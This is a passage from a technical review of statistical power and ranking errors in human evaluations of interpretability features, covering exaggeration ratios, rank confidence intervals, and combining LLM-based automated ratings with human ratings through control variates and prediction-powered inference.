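In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. Most experiments (57%) collected three ratings per item. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, the total number of raters for 28%, or the number of items for 7%.

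Card and colleagues then simulated experiments to see what such designs can detect. With the high-variance values, typical of most of the data sets they analysed, three raters and 100 items are too few to reliably detect a true difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the low-variance values, the same design still can't reliably detect a difference of 0.05. Doing so with 100 items would take ten or more ratings per item.

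The differences reported in the 117 comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.12. With three raters, 100 items and the high-variance values, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which would account for a third of the variance in the reported differences. Some of the apparent variation in how much new systems improve on old ones may therefore be noise.

If researchers publish mainly significant results, small studies should report larger differences than large ones. Card and colleagues found a weak, nonsignificant negative correlation (−0.07) between sample size and reported difference. With so few comparisons, the test could reliably detect only a correlation of about −0.17 or stronger, so the result can't establish or rule out publication bias.

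"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" also found low statistical power in comparisons without human raters. One example is MRPC, a common benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC reported an average improvement of 0.63 percentage points. With 1,725 examples, the benchmark can reliably detect only an improvement of about 1.6 points over the best system of the time.

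It is unclear whether practice has improved since then. Gehrmann and colleagues were still criticising the documentation of human evaluations in 2022. The interpretability studies from 2025 and 2026 are too few and too varied to show a trend. One had 377 raters and hundreds of features per model, but another used an intruder test with three responses per concept, the typical number at EMNLP in 2019.

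## How small studies put methods in the wrong order

A paper that finds no significant difference between methods usually still reports their scores, and readers rank the methods by those scores. If the study is small, that ranking may be wrong. When a small study does find a significant difference, its estimate of that difference is nearly always too large.

### Sign errors and exaggeration

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose asking what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times with the same design. Besides power, they calculate a sign error rate and an exaggeration ratio from the repeats that reach significance. The sign error rate is the share of these results that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of their estimates, ignoring direction, divided by the true difference.

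Suppose that method A's features are truly 3 points clearer than method B's, and that the standard error of the difference is 4 points. A study with 28 features per method has a standard error of this size if features' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the pilot by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Only estimates beyond 1.96 × 4, or 7.8 points, are significant. The true difference is 0.75 standard errors, so the chances of a significant result in each direction are

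$$\Phi(0.75 - 1.96) = 11.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(-0.75 - 1.96) = 0.3\%$$

Adding the chances of a significant result in each direction gives a power of just under 12%. About 3% of significant results (0.3 of 11.7 percentage points) favour B, the worse method. The average significant estimate is 9.8 points, more than three times the true difference of 3 points. The smallest possible significant estimate is 7.8 points, which is 2.6 times too large, so a study of this size can't produce an estimate that is both significant and close to the true difference.

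| Features per method | Power | Sign errors among significant results | Exaggeration ratio | A scores higher than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 11% | 5.3 | 67% |
| 28 | 12% | 3% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 84 | 25% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 390 | 80% | practically none | 1.1 | 99.7% |

The last column counts every study, significant or not. With 28 features per method, B scores higher in 23% of studies, so a reader who goes by whichever score is in bold will be misled that often. B's lead is significant in only about one study in 300. Nearly all the wrong orders therefore come from differences that aren't significant, and a reader who ignores those differences will rarely be misled about direction.

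Exaggeration is a more common problem than sign errors. Gelman and Carlin estimate that exaggeration starts to matter when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors when it falls below about 10%. One of their examples is a survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Support for one of the candidates moved only 7 points in the polls during the whole campaign, so they consider 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power, 24% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio would be 9.7.

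The guess at the true difference has to come from outside the study, because a study's power can't be measured from its own result. The error estimates then depend on that guess, and a sceptic can always assume a smaller difference. In the study with 28 features per method, assuming a true difference of 1 point instead of 3 raises the sign error rate from 3% to 24% and the exaggeration ratio from 3.3 to 9.4.

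*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Daniel Lakens and colleagues, argues that these numbers don't help researchers design a study or interpret its results. It recommends testing whether a difference exceeds some minimum that matters, instead of whether it exceeds zero, and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. For the 28-feature study this is 7.8 points, and calculating it requires no guess. In a reply that Lakens (2025) printed below *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Gelman still recommends the calculations for planning studies, though he seldom uses them in applied work because that work seldom selects results by significance.

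The two sides disagree less about planning than this suggests. A planner already needs to assume a difference for the power calculation, and the exaggeration ratio follows from the same two inputs. Readers of a published paper are safer using the critical effect size. If it is much larger than any difference they would have thought plausible beforehand, a significant result is probably exaggerated.

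The same pattern appears in real data. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* drew small samples from a larger data set of brain recordings. In samples of 30, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant measurements had effect sizes more than five times those in the full data. The study measured effect size as a share of variance, which grows roughly with the square of a difference. An effect size five times as large therefore means a little over twice the difference.

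An influential analysis of neuroscience research reported a median power of 21% across 49 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) calculated the power of each of the 730 studies in those meta-analyses to detect the effect its meta-analysis had estimated. The median was 23%, which corresponds to an exaggeration ratio of about 2. But power varied widely, with a median of 11% for candidate gene studies and 50% for psychology studies, and some studies had power close to 100%. Nord and colleagues conclude that low power is a serious problem but far from universal. Their figures may be too high, because a meta-analysis of exaggerated results overestimates the effect, and a larger effect is easier to detect.

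### Nine equal methods

Comparing more methods makes a misleading order more likely. Suppose nine methods are equally good, and their features' scores again have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 features each, every method's average has a standard error of 1.6 points. The best and worst of nine independent normal values are on average 2.97 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap between the top and bottom methods is about 5 points. With 28 features each, it is about 8 points. A chart of these scores would appear to show that some methods are clearly better than others.

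In the 2023 comparison of nine image models, the 3-point gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 is smaller than the spread that chance alone would produce.

Suppose one of the nine methods is truly 3 points better than the other eight, which are equal. It comes first in only 38% of studies with 28 features per method, 64% with 84, and about 98% with 390. These percentages are much lower than in the comparison of two methods because any of the other eight can score higher by chance.

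### Why the winner's score is too high

A method that ranks first is probably good, but chance has probably raised its score too. If all nine methods are equally good, the winner's lead is entirely due to chance, and its score is too high by an average of 4.2 points with 28 features per method and 2.4 points with 84.

This bias can arise before the comparison that a paper reports. Suppose a developer tries eight variants of a new SAE, has people rate 28 features from each, and compares the best variant with an existing SAE. If all nine SAEs are equally good, the chosen variant will still lead by 4 points on average. Even if the final comparison is otherwise sound, a p-value that ignores the other seven variants will be too small.

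When methods do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores of a group of methods vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and each measured score has a standard error of $s$, the best estimate of how far a method lies above the group's average is its observed lead over that average multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

For example, let $\tau$ be 2 points. With 28 features per method, $s$ is 2.8 points and the factor is 0.33, so if a method scored 5 points above average, its true score is probably only 1.7 points above average. With 84 features, it is probably 3 points above. A mixed model makes this correction automatically if it includes the method as a random effect, though nine methods give only a rough estimate of $\tau$.

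A simpler remedy is to retest the top two methods, with new raters judging new features from both. The selection doesn't bias this second set of scores. Researchers should report only the second set, because averaging it with the first would bring back half the bias.

### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

A rank can have a confidence interval, like any other estimate. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that calculates one. The interval comes from counting how many other methods are significantly better than a given method and how many are significantly worse. In a comparison of nine methods, if two are significantly better and three are significantly worse, the method's interval runs from third to sixth.

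The threshold for significance has to allow for the number of comparisons. For all nine intervals to be right at once in 95% of studies, a difference has to exceed 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.96. That is 7.2 points with 84 features per method and 3.3 points with 390. The table applies both thresholds to the same invented scores.

| Observed rank | Score | Possible ranks, 84 features each | Possible ranks, 390 features each |
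|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 1–7 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 84% | 1–8 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 83% | 1–8 | 1–6 |
| 4 | 82% | 1–8 | 2–7 |
| 5 | 81% | 1–9 | 2–8 |
| 6 | 80% | 1–9 | 3–8 |
| 7 | 79% | 1–9 | 4–8 |
| 8 | 78% | 2–9 | 5–8 |
| 9 | 74% | 5–9 | 9 |

With 84 features per method, seven of the nine methods could be the best, even though first and seventh place are 7 points apart. The larger study reliably identifies the worst method but only narrows the candidates for best to three.

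The package needs only the estimated scores and their covariances, which describe how the errors in different scores move together. The covariances matter when the same raters judge several methods, because a lenient group of raters raises all the scores without changing their order. Chetverikov and colleagues also distinguish between the interval for one method chosen in advance, which can be narrower, and intervals for all methods at once. Researchers who only want to know where their own SAE ranks need the first kind. The package can also help someone choose an SAE by listing all the methods that might be the best, or among the best two or three.

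*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) estimates the order as a whole. When only some pairs of methods have a clear order, every complete ranking that agrees with those pairs remains possible, and the number of such rankings measures how uncertain the order is. In the example with 84 features, only five of the 36 pairs differ significantly, which leaves 42,336 of the 362,880 possible orders of the nine methods. A paper could list those five pairs, which would be more informative than the column of ranks.

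### A reversal that comes from the task

All these errors come from sampling, so a larger study reduces them. It would not reduce the error that Colin and colleagues found in their control experiment. Even with uninformative images, raters in the forced-choice test scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could often eliminate the wrong image. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 27 points to 23.

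The ViT-B/32 baseline of 53.6% comes from 1,840 trials, 40 from each of 46 raters. Colin and colleagues found it significantly above 50% (p = 0.001) using a binomial test, which treats every trial as independent. But answers from the same rater tend to be right or wrong together, so the p-value probably overstates how sure we can be of the baseline.

Let $v$ be the variance of a single answer and $\rho$ the share of it that comes from differences between raters. The average of $m$ answers from one rater then has a variance of

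$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{m} = \frac{v}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the answers were independent. With 40 answers per rater, even a small $\rho$ noticeably increases the variance, because the formula multiplies it by 39.

| Standard deviation between raters | $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers | Standard error | 53.6% lies above 50% by |
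|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,840 | 1.2 points | 3.1 standard errors |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1,320 | 1.4 points | 2.6 standard errors |
| 10 points | 0.04 | 2.6 | 720 | 1.9 points | 1.9 standard errors |

The result is still significant if raters vary by 5 points, as in the imagined study, but just misses significance if they vary by 10. We don't know which value is closer to the truth. Some people may discover the elimination strategy and others may not, so skill at it could easily vary more than skill at the ordinary task. Features also differ in how much elimination helps, which the table doesn't account for. The 60.0% for ResNet-50 is much more reliable, because it came from 62 raters and is still more than 6 standard errors above 50% if they vary by 10 points.

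The reversal depends on the difference between the baselines, which is 6.4 points. The standard error of that difference is 1.8 points if raters vary by 5 points and 2.5 if they vary by 10, so the difference is 3.6 or 2.6 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that the task favoured ResNet-50.

### Neither order is established

Good evidence of a bias doesn't establish which model is clearer. If raters vary as in the imagined study, ResNet-50's original lead of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The lead is then only 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is far from significant.

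Subtracting the baselines adds their error to the original error. If the two experiments are independent and raters vary by 5 points in the control, the standard error of the corrected gap is

$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 1.8^2} = 3.1$$

The corrected gap in favour of ViT-B/32 is 3.4 points when calculated from the rounded percentages, or 4 points when calculated from the rounded results that Colin and colleagues give. Either way, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so the evidence for this order is as weak as the evidence for the original one. Detecting a true corrected gap of 3.4 points with 80% power would take about six and a half times as much data, or roughly 540 features and 410 raters per model in the main test, with the control experiment enlarged in proportion.

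The reversal also depends on subtraction being the right correction. Another way is to convert each accuracy into the share $u$ of features that raters understand, with the measured baseline $c$ in place of the usual 50% for guessing:

$$u = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

This gives 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, so the two models are practically tied. Subtraction penalises ResNet-50 more because its baseline is higher. A perfect score would be only 40 points above that baseline, compared with 46 for ViT-B/32. Neither formula is obviously right, since people can partly understand a feature and eliminate an image in the same trial. The experiment doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is clearer, and the safest reading is that raw scores from this task can't rank the two models.

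### What a larger sample can't fix

Suppose that subtraction is right, so that ViT-B/32 is clearer by 3.4 points and the task's bias adds 6.4 points to ResNet-50's score relative to ViT-B/32's. The raw scores will then favour ResNet-50 by 3 points on average, whatever the size of the study. With 28 features per model and raters in proportion, about 24% of studies would still put ViT-B/32 first by luck. That share falls to 12% with 84 features and about 0.5% with 390. Because of the bias, a larger sample makes the wrong order more likely and tends to lower its p-value.

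A control condition can reveal this kind of bias, but it has to cover every method in the comparison, because a baseline measured on one model is a poor guide to the baseline for another. It also works best on the same features as the main test, because researchers can then subtract the baseline feature by feature. This cancels some of the variation caused by features whose images make elimination easy in both conditions. The two conditions should still use different raters, since anyone who had already seen the informative images would remember them.

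Colin and colleagues changed the task to a clicking test with no wrong image to eliminate, so raters have to know where the feature is. But scoring a click requires a map of where the feature is active, and there is more than one way to calculate that map. They scored the same clicks twice, first with a method called RISE and then with another called HSIC.

| Model | Score with RISE | Rank | Score with HSIC | Rank |
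|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 1 | 73.8 | 1 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 2 | 69.2 | 4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3 | 72.2 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 4 | 72.4 | 2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 5 | 57.8 | 6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 6 | 64.9 | 5 |

ViT-B ranks first with both RISE and HSIC, and the same two models are at the bottom. That supports the paper's main claim, which compares ViT-B with the four newer models of about the same size. The order in the middle of the table is less certain. ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3 were within 0.7 points of each other with RISE, so sampling error alone could have changed their order. With HSIC, ViT-S falls about 3 points behind the other two. The raters, features and clicks are the same in both columns, so this change doesn't come from a new sample, and recruiting more people wouldn't show which map is better to score against.

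## Using automated ratings to extend a small human sample

Detecting a 3-point difference between two methods requires human ratings of about 390 features from each. Researchers can use a language model to run the same test on thousands of features at little cost. For image models, a similarity measure can serve as the automated rating. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a feature most strongly and use a second network to turn each one into a list of numbers. They then average the similarity of all pairs. A high average means that the images have something in common.

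Researchers can use automated scores instead of human ratings, or they can have people rate a random subset of the features and use those ratings to correct the automated scores.

### Replacing people

With 5,000 features per method and a standard deviation of 15 points between features, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points. Sampling error is now very small, but the automated rater's bias remains. A bias that affects both methods equally cancels out of the difference. For example, Paulo and Belrose found that people scored higher than the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most features in the intruder test, which wouldn't matter if the model underrated both methods by the same amount. But if A and B are equally good and the model overrates A by 3 points relative to B, the study will show a 3-point lead for A, ten standard errors from zero.

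An automated rater's bias can differ between methods. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and one method describes it as responding to "animals". If the rater checks the description only against strongly activating images, it gives it the top score, because all of those images show animals. This favors methods that write overly general descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions favor overly general or overly specific ones, and only five passed. Dreyer and colleagues' similarity measure could have a different bias, since it gives low scores to abstract features whose images look different, even if people can see the connection.

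Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide data on such a bias in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They compared five methods of describing neurons, using first the image-and-text model SigLIP as the rater and then crowdworkers, who judged descriptions of 100 neurons from each of two image models. The score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. For one image model, ViT-B/16, the five methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of rater. For the other, ResNet-50, the methods INVERT and DnD scored 0.187 and 0.153 with SigLIP, but 0.126 and 0.158 with crowdworkers. The differences between INVERT and DnD under the two kinds of rater have opposite signs and are about four standard errors apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper nevertheless describes the order of the methods as stable.

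The winning method had also learned from SigLIP's labels. On ViT-B/16, it led the runner-up by 0.112 in SigLIP's scores but by only 0.028 in the crowdworkers' scores. Crowdworkers' errors lower all the human scores, which partly explains the smaller lead.

### How closely automated scores match human ones

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues released their human responses, partly so that others could develop automated measures. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published one such measure, an automated forced-choice test. More recent studies report how strongly automated and human scores of single features correlate.

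| Study | Automated rater | Features | People | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, intruder test | 56 | The two authors | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Small text-similarity model | 56 | The two authors | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, predicting when a feature is active | 30 | 3 annotators | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
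| Dreyer and colleagues | Image similarity | — | Over 218 crowdworkers in several studies | Above 0.74 | — |

The intervals come from a standard approximation. It converts the correlation $r$ to $z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ features, and converts the endpoints back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.74 and 30 features, $z$ is 0.95 ± 0.38, which gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.87 for the correlation.

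Jin and colleagues had each annotator describe the 30 features and then make 450 predictions about when those features would be active. GPT-5-mini made the same prediction as the annotators 97.3% of the time, but most of the predictions were easy. The correlation of 0.74 is more relevant here because it measures whether the model and the annotators agree about which features score higher. It is the average of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators, who all judged the same 30 features.

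The 30 features came from two kinds of SAE, but the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each kind, so we can't tell whether GPT-5-mini favours one of them. In the main comparison, the new SAE scored only 0.3 percentage points higher than its baseline, so a tiny bias could have reversed the order. Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5 and got the same order for all five kinds of SAE, but two models from the same company may share a bias.

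Paulo and Belrose also had two people score the same 40 features, with three to five trials each. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. These correlations also depend on how much the features vary in clarity. The features in this study ranged from very clear to unintelligible, and the same model would correlate less with people on a set of features that were all fairly clear.

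### Combining both kinds of score

For one method, let $y$ be a feature's human score and $a$ its automated score. The researchers score $N$ features automatically, draw $n$ of them at random, and have people rate those. The combined estimate of the average human score is

$$\hat\mu = \bar y_n - \lambda\,(\bar a_n - \bar a_N)$$

Suppose the rated features have an average automated score of 76, and all $N$ features average 74. This suggests that the rated features are slightly clearer than usual. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the researchers lower the human average by 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 points. The difference between the two automated averages is zero on average over many random draws, so the correction adds no bias for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the automated rater is poor. Statisticians call the automated score $a$ a control variate, and the same idea underlies a family of methods called prediction-powered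 inference.

If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the average $\bar a_N$ has almost no error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_y\sigma_a + \lambda^2\sigma_a^2}{n}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations. This is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_y/\sigma_a$, which is the slope of a regression of human scores on automated ones. Substituting that value gives

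$$\frac{\sigma_y^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

Each human-rated feature is then worth $1/(1-r^2)$ features without automated scores.

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Worth of one human-rated feature | Features per method to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 | 355 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 | 295 |
| 0.74 | 45% | 2.2 | 175 |
| 0.84 | 29% | 3.4 | 115 |

The gain is smaller when there are few automated scores. At a correlation of 0.74, it falls from 2.2 to 2.0 with ten times as many automated scores as human-rated features, and to 1.4 with twice as many.

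An automated score that has a correlation of only 0.3 with human ratings hardly helps. In a study with 84 features per method, it lowers the minimum detectable difference from 6.5 points to 6.2, whereas a correlation of 0.74 lowers it to 4.4. In the original form of prediction-powered inference, which sets $\lambda$ to 1, a weak score can even make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this happens when the variance of the automated scores is more than twice their covariance with the human ones. If the human and automated scores have equal variance, the estimate is less precise whenever the correlation is below 0.5, and at 0.3 its variance is 40% larger. *PPI++* (2023) avoids the problem by estimating the best $\lambda$ from the data. With only 30 human-rated features, however, errors in the estimated $\lambda$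 mean that a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by about 6% instead of 9%.

Researchers planning a study rarely have a precise estimate of the correlation between human and automated ratings. The interval of 0.52 to 0.87 from 30 features means that, with automated ratings added, each human-rated feature could be worth between 1.4 and 4.1 features with human ratings alone. A study planned for a correlation of 0.74 would need about 60% more human-rated features if the true correlation were 0.52.

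### Noise that automated scores can't remove

An automated score can predict how clear a feature is, but not whether a particular rater will make a lucky guess. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, included this noise when they applied control variates to ratings of machine-written text. For $k$ independent responses per feature, their formula becomes

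$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_F^2(1-\rho^2) + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the automated score and the feature's *true* coherence, and $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the between-feature and residual variances. The second term doesn't contain $\rho$. The table uses the imagined study's variances.

| Responses per feature | Correlation with measured scores if $\rho$ = 0.8 | Worth of one human-rated feature if $\rho$ = 0.8 | The same with a perfect automated score |
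|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Automated scores help most when a study has few features and many responses for each. If people's responses are already spread over thousands of features, there is little between-feature error left to remove. Even with automated scores, spreading responses over more features gives a more precise result than collecting more responses per feature.

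Savings have been small in studies of text. Chaganty and colleagues reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. Their automated scores correlated well with human ratings of whole systems' average quality, but the correlation for one system's individual answers was 0.31. The saving depends on the correlation for individual items. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used newer automated raters to estimate how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's. The best ready-made raters, including GPT-4, reduced the number of human judgements needed by 12.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Training a rater on existing human judgements of other models raised the saving to 24.8%. GPT-4 gave biased estimates when used without human judgements.

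### A separate correction for each method

Pooling the human-rated features of all methods to estimate a single correction can be a mistake. Suppose A and B both have a true average of 80, and $\lambda$ is 1 for simplicity.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated average over all features | 78 | 72 |
| Human minus automated average on the rated features | +2 | +8 |
| Average with separate corrections | 80 | 80 |
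| Average with a shared correction of +5 | 83 | 77 |

A shared correction adds the same number to both averages, so it leaves the automated rater's false 6-point difference unchanged. People therefore have to rate a random subset of features from every method.

The best $\lambda$ can also differ between methods. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the correlation between GPT-5-mini's and GPT-5's scores ranged from 0.81 for one kind of SAE to 0.94 for two others. With at least 128 features of each kind, that gap is too large to be chance. Using one $\lambda$ for all methods only loses some precision, as long as each method's correction uses its own averages.

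A mixed model can do all of this at once:

`y ~ x * auto + (x | rater) + (1 | feature)`

Here `auto` is a feature's automated score minus the average automated score of *all* scored features from the same SAE, including those that nobody rated. The coefficient of `x` is then the corrected difference between A and B, and the term `x * auto` gives each SAE its own $\lambda$. If the researchers instead subtract one shared average from both SAEs' scores, the coefficient of `x` compares features of A and B that have equal automated scores, which can remove a real advantage. The model keeps the raters' slopes because automated scores don't measure how much raters differ. With only a handful of raters, that variation may still be the largest source of error.

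Some ways of combining automated and human ratings leave the bias in place. In their main results, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's score for each image as a starting probability and updated it with two crowdworkers' answers. They chose this approach because it gave smaller errors in a test on five neurons with clear concepts. But two answers often can't outweigh a starting probability close to 0 or 1. On ViT-B/16, this approach nearly doubled the lead of the method trained on SigLIP's labels, from 0.028 with human answers alone to 0.052.

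### Intervals for combined estimates

The usual 95% interval also works for a combined estimate if the human sample is large enough. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered intervals in rankings of language models, using correct labels for only 5% of the questions. On three benchmarks, the intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time. These rates are too uncertain to show whether the intervals were slightly too narrow.

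Newer methods handle more complicated designs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) calculates intervals for ranks and gives the automated rater a separate weight for each model. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine several automated raters that differ in cost and accuracy. They send more of the uncertain cases to people, then reweight the results so that this selection doesn't bias the average. Researchers lose this protection against bias if they choose the uncertain features by hand and analyse them as if they were a random subset.

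*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their guarantee if the decision to stop depends on the data. This happens when researchers keep adding human ratings until the difference becomes significant. To avoid the problem, they can fix the number of human-rated features in advance, or use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that stays valid whenever they stop.
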